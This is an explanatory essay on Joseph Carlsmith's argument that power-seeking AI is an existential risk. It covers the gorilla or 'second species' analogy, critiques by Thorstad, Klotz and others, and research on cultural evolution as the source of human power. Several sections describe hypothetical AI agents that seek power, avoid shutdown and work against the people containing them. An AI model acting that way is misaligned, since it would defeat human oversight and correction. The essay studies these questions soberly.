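# Carlsmith's Intelligence Backdrop: Human Power, Cognitive Abilities and AI Risk

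## What Carlsmith claims about intelligence and human power

Carlsmith's intelligence backdrop is a general argument for caution about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set it out in the opening pages of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He argues that people have transformed the planet as no other species has, largely through their cognitive abilities, so building agents with much stronger abilities than ours is dangerous.

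The report is about the chance that AI systems that people have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of this by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and he wanted more to lay out the argument for others to debate than to defend a number.

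The estimate rests on six premises, each assuming the ones before it. By 2070, (1) people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build such systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

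The backdrop precedes the six premises and consists of two claims, that "intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world" and that "building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire". Carlsmith assigns probabilities to the premises but not to these claims, so a reader who doubts the backdrop must work out which premises rely on it. The first premise does, because it defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as science, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. This definition links ability to power for each task. The fifth premise relies on the same link, but on a scale large enough to displace everyone. The backdrop and the first premise match only loosely, as Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote saying that the backdrop may require fuller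 automation of human cognitive abilities than the premise does.

### Human control and human minds

Carlsmith starts from the claim that humans are unusual because they exert intentional control over their environment on an unprecedented scale and with unprecedented sophistication. His examples are the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator near Geneva) and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an enormous open pit in Utah. The word "intentional" excludes cases like photosynthetic bacteria, which changed the Earth more thoroughly than any mine when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago, but did so without intending to.

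Carlsmith tentatively explains human power by saying that "something about our minds seems centrally important." No other species matches people at planning, learning, reasoning, communicating, remembering, imagining, explaining, experimenting or cooperating. These abilities, at work within "the culture and technology we inherit and create", give people the collective power to transform the world. He claims that minds are central to achievements such as building Tokyo, which also depended on inherited tools and knowledge. The rival explanation from culture disputes how central minds are.

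He calls this loose cluster of abilities "intelligence" and adds that very little will depend on the term. He explains in a footnote that "more intelligent than humans" means better than humans at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, not having more "optimization power" or being better at "solving problems" or "achieving objectives".

Without that exclusion, the first claim would be nearly a tautology. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve objectives, "intelligent agents are powerful" would amount to saying that agents who are good at getting what they want are good at getting what they want, and no fact about humans or machines could count against it. On Carlsmith's definition the claim can be false, because a being could reason, remember and plan better than any human and still change very little if it lacked tools, allies or money, or if the world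 were too unpredictable for extra planning to help. Whether better cognition brings greater control is therefore an empirical question, and his main evidence is the human record.

It remains somewhat unclear which abilities count as "intelligence". The list in the main text includes cooperation, while the shorter list in the footnote doesn't name it but ends in "etc". This matters because the more social abilities "intelligence" includes, the easier it is to credit intelligence with things that a critic would credit to society.

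Carlsmith also anticipates the objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank one mind above another. He replies that how good a house is to live in also depends on many things, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. This seems right when one mind is ahead on nearly everything, but it helps less with a system that is far above humans in some abilities and below them in others. Comparing such a system with humans is more like choosing between a city flat and a farmhouse, so "more intelligent than humans" has to be spelled out ability by ability.

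### Room above the human level

Carlsmith next claims that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". Human thinking, even in groups and with the help of technology, depends on the brain, an organ with particular constraints. Other possible systems, biological or artificial, would be free of some or all of those constraints. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that such systems could learn, communicate, reason and solve problems much better than humans can. His footnotes give figures, and he takes the comparison to computers from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

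| | Human brain | Computer hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of basic operations | Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second | Clocks tick about 2 billion times a second, roughly ten million times faster |
| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | Light travels at 300 million metres a second, roughly a million times faster |
| Size | About 100 billion neurons and 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses (the connections between them), all inside a skull | Supercomputers can fill a warehouse |
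| Power | About 20 watts | No comparable ceiling |
| Upkeep and copying | Tires after hours, degrades after decades | Easier to edit and duplicate; information moves more easily between machines |

These ratios compare the speed of components, which is not enough to determine ability. Shops already sold desktop computers with 2-gigahertz processors in 2001, and those machines could not hold a conversation. One tick of a clock also doesn't do the same work as one firing of a neuron. The brain is slow but does an enormous number of things at once. If each of its synapses, using the lower figure of 100 trillion, passed a signal a hundred times a second, that would make 10 quadrillion events a second, about five million times the number of ticks of a 2-gigahertz clock. That rate is generous, since most neurons fire much less often. By this count, which doesn't measure intelligence either, the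 brain is ahead of the single processor by almost as much as it was behind on the first count.

The figures do support something narrower. They make it hard to believe that the brain's limits are limits on thinking as such. They also make it plausible that, once a program can do some piece of reasoning as well as a person, faster hardware can do it sooner and more hardware can run more copies. High clock rates alone don't produce such a program, which also depends on algorithms and training. Carlsmith claims little more than this, writing that the gaps make "the eventual possibility of very dramatic differences in ability especially salient".

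Carlsmith also notes that cognitive ability varies among people and varies more across species, which suggests that the human level is not a natural ceiling. Variation among people is fairly weak support, because it shows that ability can exceed the average person's but not how far it can exceed the best person's. He also cites the successes of artificial systems, which are better evidence because they concern ability directly. By 2021 machines had approached or passed human performance in calculation, game-playing and image recognition. These were narrow tasks, but the list has grown a great deal since.

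A mind with abilities far above the human level might be only somewhat more powerful than a human one if each gain in planning or memory brought less additional control than the one before. The backdrop includes no estimate of how quickly power grows with ability. It includes only the human case, in which a lot of ability went along with a lot of power.

### What agency adds

Carlsmith's first claim is about intelligent *agency*, which involves more than ability. An agent, loosely, pursues objectives guided by models of the world. For example, someone who wants to travel to New York buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. People already create limited non-human agents when they breed animals or train game-playing programs, but when Carlsmith was writing, none of these could plan, learn or communicate as people do. He expects people will eventually be able to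 create agents that rival or exceed humans, unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice to hold back or something else disrupts scientific progress.

Later in the report, Carlsmith defines an agent more precisely. It must do something close enough to planning (using a model of the world to choose actions whose outcomes rate well by its criteria) that people can predict its behaviour on that basis. It need not contain an explicit formula for its objective or maximise anything. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, although its world is only a Go board. Thermostats and forest fires do not, and neither does a language model that merely writes an excellent business plan, unless it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own. He names a lack of clarity about these concepts as one of his top candidates for how arguments of this type might mislead.

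The second claim, that people should approach the creation of much more intelligent agents with "extreme caution", covers new biological agents as well as machines. Other writers defend it by comparing humans with other species, a comparison Carlsmith finds "suggestive, but far from airtight". He argues more simply that human agency has been an unprecedentedly powerful force, even on the scale of the Earth's history. If people release much more of that force in non-human form, it is reasonable to expect dramatic effects, and "reasonable to wonder how well we will be able to control the results". Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely could still accept this conclusion.

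Carlsmith is most concerned about agents that plan, unlike a fire, which spreads without a plan. His central hypothesis is that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will, by default, have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. "Instrumental" means that the agent need not value power for itself. By "power" he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, so an agent with almost any objective may have a use for it.

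If people lost control of such an agent and its objectives were bad, the harm would differ in kind from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, because a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with better plans than theirs. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it doesn't try to spread or hinder the cleanup. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer comparisons, since evolution or a programmer has shaped them to copy themselves, but they can't anticipate what the people containing them will do.

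This is why Carlsmith regards power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. A faulty system that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has. It will not try to keep that power when people move to stop it, so they would have time to notice the problem and correct it. This argument does not cover harm that people might do on purpose with very capable AI, and Carlsmith says he is examining one specific worry among many. The argument also depends on the hypothesis about incentives, which he states in the backdrop and defends only later. In summarising the backdrop, he rightly claims only that building such agents seems like it could risk human disempowerment, "at least in principle".

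### The later versions

In March 2022 Carlsmith presented the backdrop again in a lecture for Harvard Effective Altruism, which he posted as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He now describes intelligent agency as a force for transforming the world "on purpose", which makes intention part of the claim. He also joins the two claims with "because of that", so the call for caution explicitly follows from the power of agency.

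The larger change is in how Carlsmith describes the source of human power. He writes that humans have "a kind of 'oomph'", a word he says he chose for its vagueness. He attributes it to a cluster of mental abilities that interact with culture and technology, and he allows that various factors explain human power. He then says that whatever it is about human minds that produces the oomph has very plausibly not reached its limit. This account is more candid about the uncertainty but harder to check. Readers can often tell whether a machine could do better at memory or deduction, but it is less clear how they could judge this for a factor nobody has identified.

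The lecture also describes building such agents as the "invention of a new species", one that is "smarter, and therefore possibly quite a bit more powerful, than we are". The 2021 backdrop used this image only with reservations, and its argument supports nothing stronger than "possibly".

A year later Carlsmith (2023), in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced an edited text less than half as long as the original. It was to appear in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on how much the far future should count in present decisions. In the conclusion, Carlsmith still gives an estimate greater than 10%, now calls the fire "a hotter fire than we have ever tried to handle", and writes that people are learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species", potentially "much more powerful than we are". The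 2021 backdrop described agents much more *intelligent* than humans and treated their power as something to argue for, whereas the later description of the new species already includes the power. Compressing the argument this way is reasonable in a closing summary, but this summary relies more on the comparison between species than the 2021 text did.

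## From human dominance to AI risk: the gorilla problem

In writing about AI risk, the best-known comparison between humans and other species comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the fifth chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage. Gorillas now have essentially no future beyond the one people allow them, and Russell supposes that they would strongly disapprove if they could discuss it. He asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines, and calls this the gorilla problem.

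Russell introduces the gorilla problem by claiming that people's control over the environment and other species is "a result of our intelligence". Carlsmith claims only that minds seem central to this control, and he allows for debate about whether intelligence, even in the context of accumulating culture and technology, is the best explanation of it. If intelligence produced human control by itself, greater intelligence in machines would be enough to threaten that control. It might not be enough if intelligence works only together with other things, such as inherited tools or a large population.

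Nick Bostrom used a similar comparison in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compared Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He said their brains are "basically the same thing", although Witten's is a little larger and perhaps wired somewhat differently. Only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor, too few for evolution to build complicated new mechanisms, so fairly minor changes must have taken us from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. Bostrom accepts that technology is the immediate cause of human productivity but regards the mind as the ultimate cause, so he infers that another change in what does the thinking could also have enormous consequences. Chimpanzees are about twice as strong as fit men, pound for pound, yet their fate depends more on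 what people do than on what they do themselves.

Bostrom's comparison makes it plausible that a small change in the brain was necessary for everything people have built since. It doesn't show that the change was sufficient, because people had brains about as large as ours for most of the last 300,000 years without building anything like a missile.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called the idea the "second species argument" in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He expects AI systems to become better than people at the tasks "by which we maintain and exert" control. If those systems don't want to obey, humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. This version is more careful than Russell's or Bostrom's because it requires superiority at the tasks that matter for control and includes a condition about what the systems want.

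### The argument step by step

The research group AI Impacts summarises the reasoning in three claims in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). Humans control the world mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. Therefore, if another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future, which will lose most of its value. And AI will be that species. The word "therefore" conceals a large step, which is easier to examine when it has a line of its own:

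1. Humans dominate other species.
2. They do so because their cognitive abilities are superior.
3. Other agents with the same kind of superiority over humans would come to dominate humans.
4. AI agents could have that superiority.
5. So building such agents would put human control at risk.

This conclusion is weaker than the one in AI Impacts' version. To conclude that the future would lose most of its value, one would also need a claim about what the new agents would do with it.

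The first step is broadly right. AI Impacts uses "dominance" to mean that when people and animals want to use the same land, people tend to get their way. Carlsmith notes that this has limits, and rats, for example, are hard to get out of cities. People who credit culture and cooperation for human dominance dispute the second step, and the fourth depends on the argument that human abilities are far from any hard limit.

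The third step is the weakest, because it turns an explanation of one past difference into a rule for every level of ability. Such generalizations often fail. For example, a factory may outsell its rival because its machines are faster, but once both can make more than customers will buy, a third factory with even faster machines gains little. We can't tell from human dominance over gorillas whether cognitive ability works the same way.

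### Mice, moths and calculators

The rule that more intelligent species control less intelligent ones fits other animals poorly. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't clearly dominated them in any sense. Someone who knew about every species except humans would have little reason to expect the most intelligent animals to be in charge.

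AI Impacts also mentions calculators, which are better than every human at sums but don't dominate humans. The example illustrates that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term and that it isn't clear which of them a species must be best at. Carlsmith's definition of intelligence excludes calculators, since they can't plan, learn or communicate, but it doesn't specify which abilities matter for control.

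A defender of the argument can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, or only when the right abilities occur together. An animal that can plan but can't explain its plans has to carry them out alone. Once it can also talk and make tools, it can recruit others, equip them and improve the plan next time. If chimpanzees and elephants are below such a threshold, their lack of control over mice and moths isn't evidence about agents above it. Bostrom's comparison supports this reply, because if a small difference in brains separates Kanzi from Witten, power must rise very steeply with ability somewhere between them.

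This reply supports the second step better than the third. Humans are already above the threshold, so the argument about AI depends on how power grows with intelligence beyond it. Power might keep rising steeply, in which case a much more intelligent agent could be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Or the threshold might be more like literacy, where being able to read is a huge advantage but reading twice as fast as other readers adds much less. In that case, humans could still understand roughly what a rival AI system was doing and organise against it, which gorillas can't do when loggers arrive.

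The cleverest people don't rule over everyone else. This is only weak evidence against a steep rise in power with intelligence, because the range of human ability is narrow compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. No known species is far enough above the human level to provide better evidence.

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report, many of which he published in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). In one review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that a dangerous AI system would emerge in a world full of other advanced systems, and that competition usually keeps badly behaved agents in check, citing Amazon and China as examples. Carlsmith replied that no single human has taken over the world either, and that human institutions constantly check one another, yet chimpanzees have still lost out to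 humans as a whole. He imagined powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. These systems might be evenly matched, but people could no longer compete with any of them.

The reply shows that people could lose control without any one machine winning it, but not that they would fall so far behind. Aschenbrenner expects people to have plenty of capable AI on their side, which chimpanzees never had. Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted more attention to the advantages people might have besides intelligence. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith names some, including existing military power and control over computing hardware, but he thinks that without a way to build powerful systems that don't seek power, relying on them would be "a temporary fix if it works at all". He assumes that the most advanced systems would keep getting more capable, but the third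 step was supposed to establish whether that would keep increasing their power over people.

### Agents that people design

Carlsmith considers another difference more important than the example of the mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build intelligent agents and how much power they give them. Developers can at least try to choose an agent's goals and test it before deploying it. So even if greater intelligence does make an agent able to dominate humans, people might build only agents that don't want to, or might prevent them from doing so.

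Carlsmith qualifies this reassurance in a footnote. He writes that it is "a substantially further question" whether people will control the process well enough, and he finds the similarities between evolution and modern machine learning "somewhat sobering". He explains in a later section that many training methods search through possible systems and keep the ones that score well, without setting the systems' objectives directly. Evolution similarly favoured creatures that passed on their genes. Humans ended up wanting things that usually went along with this, such as sex and social status, and many now use birth control. This problem would remain even if the score captured exactly the behaviour the designers wanted, because a system can score well while pursuing a different objective.

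Carlsmith gives two simpler examples. The computer scientists Ackley and Littman ran a simulation of evolution in which agents could hide from predators in trees. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave. In the second example, which is hypothetical, a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in a system's training. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and would then follow the arrow in a new maze even when the exit is elsewhere.

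Evolution may be a poor guide to AI training, and Ben Garfinkel, another of the reviewers, was sceptical of the analogy. Unlike evolution, developers have foresight and can try to stop their systems from seeking power. Carlsmith acknowledges this difference and calls it an open empirical question how often training will produce the wrong objectives. Answering that question will require studying AI systems, because gorillas did not design humans.

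Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, calls the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk and reduces it to two lines. The premise is that AGIs (artificial general intelligences, machines with the full range of human cognitive abilities) would be like a second advanced species, "more powerful than humans", and the conclusion is "That's scary." He repeats his earlier reservation, calling this "very far from airtight logic", but values it as an intuition pump, an example that makes a conclusion feel natural without proving it. He takes the same view of comparing AGIs to aliens on their way to Earth. News of such aliens would be frightening, but in the case of AI "we get to build the aliens in question".

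The two-line version, like the closing summary of Carlsmith's shortened report, assumes that the new species is powerful, so someone who doubts that greater intelligence brings greater power has no reason to accept the premise. In a footnote, Carlsmith says that if there is time, he might add that people won't be able to stop superintelligent systems whose goals conflict with human interests. This includes the condition about goals that Ngo stated in 2020.

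### Longevity and motive

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), David Klotz of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart questions whether general intelligence is as successful as the human case makes it look. He measures success by how long a species or lineage lasts. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, roughly 1,500 times as long. Intelligence doesn't seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions either. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and lived in burrows or water. Klotz also cites research showing that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. He argues that only a generally intelligent species produces threats to its own existence, such as nuclear war and engineered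 pandemics.

Some of these comparisons are uneven. For example, the figure for horseshoe crabs covers a group of related genera, while the figure for humans covers one species. Klotz also concedes that he is comparing humans with lineages that happen to have survived. The main weakness in using his paper against the gorilla problem is that the gorilla problem concerns control, and a species can last a very long time without it. Horseshoe crabs have been around for 450 million years, but they can't stop drug companies from catching hundreds of thousands of them each year and drawing their blood to test vaccines for contamination.

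Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that general intelligence gives them "extraordinary instrumental power", which is most of what the argument requires from the human case. He also urges caution about AGI, but for a reason Russell and Carlsmith don't rely on. He thinks even an AI system with good goals might endanger itself and others, because general intelligence lets an agent change its surroundings in ways it can't fully predict.

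David Thorstad, a philosopher who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, raises a more damaging objection, about what AI systems would want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that although power is useful for many goals, the leading arguments don't show that AI agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI agents would care so little about such things that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

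Thorstad doubts that ordinary faults in training would produce agents like that. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would have a flawed goal without being dangerous, and he notes that many examples of training gone wrong come from very simple systems. He also told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because that would cause unnecessary harm. This is weak evidence, because what a chatbot writes about an imaginary case may differ from what a capable agent does with a real task and real power.

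He also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In their simplified model of decision-making, an agent moves between states and receives a reward for each. They proved that if you shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the results favour the choice that leaves more options open as favour the one that leaves fewer. Shutdown leaves no options, so most agents in this model would avoid it. Thorstad answers by adding "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains so many options that, by the same reasoning, most agents would go there. Either developers could make dangerous agents harmless by giving them access to Dreamland, or counting possible rewards reveals little about how a trained agent will behave. The second conclusion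 seems right, because training doesn't pick rewards by shuffling them.

Carlsmith had considered a related objection in 2021, that many people don't seem to seek power. He replied that whether people seek power depends on their circumstances. Most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort would probably be wasted, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This is a good answer to someone who thinks people have little use for power. It's less effective against Thorstad, whose example is a man who could rob a bank and get away with it, and only his values stop him. The disagreement is then about whether AI systems will have values that stop them from taking power when it's easy to get.

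Thorstad does not claim that AI will never seek power, and his argument does not show that highly intelligent agents would be unable to take control. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat whether AI systems would seek power and whether they could get it as separate questions. The third step of the gorilla argument, that superior agents "would come to dominate" humans, conflates these questions. If the argument shows only that they *could*, it doesn't follow that humans would actually lose control, but people still have good reason to be careful, since it is risky to build something that can overpower you before you know its goals.

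The gorillas' case suggests that AI systems might harm people with less indifference than Thorstad describes. Few people have ever wanted to rule over gorillas, and many want to protect them. Gorillas still lost much of their forest to farmers, loggers and miners who wanted the land and didn't care enough about the animals living on it. AI systems could treat people similarly without wanting to rule the world. However, AI developers can train their systems to look after people, whereas nobody trained the loggers to look after gorillas.

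## Culture and cooperation as the source of human power

People who credit culture for human dominance reject the second step of the gorilla argument, which attributes that dominance to superior cognitive abilities. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, makes their case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people aren't clever enough as individuals to survive in most places where humans live. They survive because they inherit cumulative culture, which is the knowledge, tools and practices that build up over generations as people learn from one another.

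Henrich points to stranded European explorers. In 1846, sea ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. About 105 men later abandoned the ships, and all died. Inuit families survived in the same region because they knew how to hunt seals at breathing holes, build snow houses and sew warm clothing. In Australia in 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food and began eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. They didn't learn all the steps that make it safe, and they wasted away despite eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

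The explorers had the same kind of brain as the people who lived there, so a difference in brains can't explain why one group died where the other did well. But a chimpanzee couldn't have learned to live as the Inuit did, even if Inuit parents had raised it. The stories are good evidence that human intelligence isn't enough on its own, but they don't suggest that it's unimportant. In a footnote that cites Henrich, Carlsmith concedes that intelligence isn't enough, saying that in many environments one person with no help and no education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee.

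### How knowledge accumulates

In Henrich's explanation, people copy those who are successful or respected, often without knowing which parts of their behavior matter. Some copies are slightly better than the original, through luck or experiment, and other people copy those. Over many generations, the small improvements add up to techniques that nobody could have invented alone.

His best example is cassava, a South American root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the solids from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide harms people over years, too slowly for most to connect it with their food. A cook who relied on her own experience might well boil the roots and skip the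 other steps. Portuguese traders took cassava to West Africa without the methods for processing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa.

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe a connected population whose members learn from one another as a "collective brain". A larger population has more people who might come up with something new, and it is less likely to lose a rare skill when a few experts die. Most inventions recombine existing ideas, so it also helps if people who know different things meet. As evidence, Henrich and Muthukrishna note that several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the ideas behind them were already circulating.

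Too much contact can lead everyone to settle early on the same mediocre solution. Electric cars, for example, made up more than a third of American car production in 1900. The Model T beat them on price and range in 1908, and they largely disappeared from American roads for a century.

Growing populations also tend to split up, so size helps only if people keep cooperating. Henrich credits institutions with much of this cooperation. Marriage ties, shared religions, markets and laws let people deal with others far outside their families, which is how strangers could build a city like Tokyo together. Schools pass on what earlier generations learned.

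### Apes, toddlers and a wheel

If people depend on learning from others, they should be unusually good at it from an early age. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

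| | Physical tasks solved | Social tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33 to 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33 to 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees at reasoning about objects and did about twice as well on the social tasks. Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and colleagues objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair because humans tested everyone. The children dealt with their own species and had a parent nearby, while the apes had to read another species' signals through a barrier. This objection weakens the social result much more than the physical one. The physical result is limited in a different way, because two-year-olds have years of mental development ahead of them. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, and the study can't show how much of that advantage comes from growing up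 and how much from being taught.

Cassava processing suggests that a technique can improve even if nobody understands it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to reproduce this in a laboratory experiment, described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. French students, in chains of five, moved weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a one-metre track. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154.

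After their attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged about 4.6 correct answers and the fifth about 4.5, compared with 3.3 expected from guessing. In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the centre of mass lies. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors learned more about it but less about the other.

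In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak, a psychologist at the University of Lyon, describes a problem with the test. Students could answer that there was "no difference" between the wheels, which was always wrong. Those who assumed that each of the three possible answers was correct equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, which would have hidden some of their understanding. When his team rebuilt the wheel and removed that option, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

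In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 participants and saw the same general trend in speed. They argue that the task shows what people do but can't show how they think, and that social learning and causal reasoning are inseparable.

Even without the flaw in the test, flat scores would show only that understanding didn't grow along the chain. Every student could still have used some understanding to choose the next arrangement. Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random", and the students did mostly avoid arrangements that would slow the wheel down. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a design can improve faster than anyone's understanding of it. Bows and kayaks have many more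 interacting parts than the wheel, so the gap could be larger for them.

### Why the size of a group might matter

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned the claim about group size into a mathematical model. In it, N people learn a skill, such as making nets, by trying to copy the best net-maker. Most do worse than the person they copy, but occasionally someone does better. The most common result is worse than the original by α, and results vary around that point with a spread β.

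The change in average skill from one generation to the next depends on a gain and a loss. The gain comes from copying the best person instead of an average one. In the model the best of N people is ahead of the average by β ln N (ln is the natural logarithm), because a larger group is more likely to include somebody exceptional. The loss comes from imperfect copying. It equals α − 0.577β, slightly less than α, because a few very good results pull the average copy above the most common one. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

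change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

For a difficult skill with α seven times β, the average stays the same when ln N = 7 − 0.577, or about 616 learners. With 1,000 learners, average skill grows by about 0.48β per generation. With 300, it declines by about 0.72β, even though the learners are just as clever and try just as hard. The decline continues until people are left with an easier version of the skill that a group of their size can maintain. Harder skills need many more people. If α is eight times β, the threshold rises to about 1,674.

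Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from about the last 3,500 years. Henrich believes that Tasmanians also lost warm clothing and fishing. He estimates 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill and assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. Stone tools improved somewhat during the same period, which fits the model if they were easier to copy.

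Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, to answer the objection that Tasmanians may have stopped making things because they no longer needed them. Both groups lived on a cold coast and ate seals and birds, but the Fuegians had nets, barbed spears, bone-tipped arrows and sewn clothing. They had also kept in touch with larger populations to the north.

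Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the history. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which are harder to make. If they are right, this is the opposite of what the model predicts, which is that difficult skills are lost and easy ones kept.

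Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best person available. And of eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, only two found that population size mattered.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. The objection about parents is the easiest to answer because the 2004 paper had already considered it. If learners sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The model fails only if nobody ever copies more skilled people, which is hard to believe when people can see whose nets catch fish.

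Their reply to the eight studies is weaker. They say that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census doesn't measure when neighbouring groups are in constant contact. This is reasonable, but it means many of the failed tests don't count against the theory until somebody measures contact between groups. They left Tasmania for a separate paper. The objection about bone points is the most damaging of the three, and nobody has measured α and β for bone points or baskets, so Tasmania is at best an illustration of the model.

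### The case for individual reasoning

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, defends the older view in *The cognitive niche* (2010). He argues that plants and animals evolve defences over many generations, but people can work out how to overcome those defences within a lifetime, using traps, poisons and cooking. They can do this because they understand cause and effect, so someone who knows why a snare holds a rabbit can redesign it for a bird.

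Pinker thinks that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. Know-how is especially good to trade, since you still have it after giving it away, and language makes the trade easy. He disagrees with Henrich mostly about where new ideas come from. Henrich and Muthukrishna quote an earlier book in which Pinker wrote that "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and invents something, and they call this kind of explanation the "myth of the heroic brain".

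Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, accept that nobody could work out alone everything needed to survive in a given habitat. But they say that everybody is clever enough to acquire each *piece* of that knowledge, and that without this ability, which they call technical reasoning, a rich culture would be useless to the people who inherited it. Technical reasoning lets someone who has cut a tomato with a knife see that a saw will cut a board.

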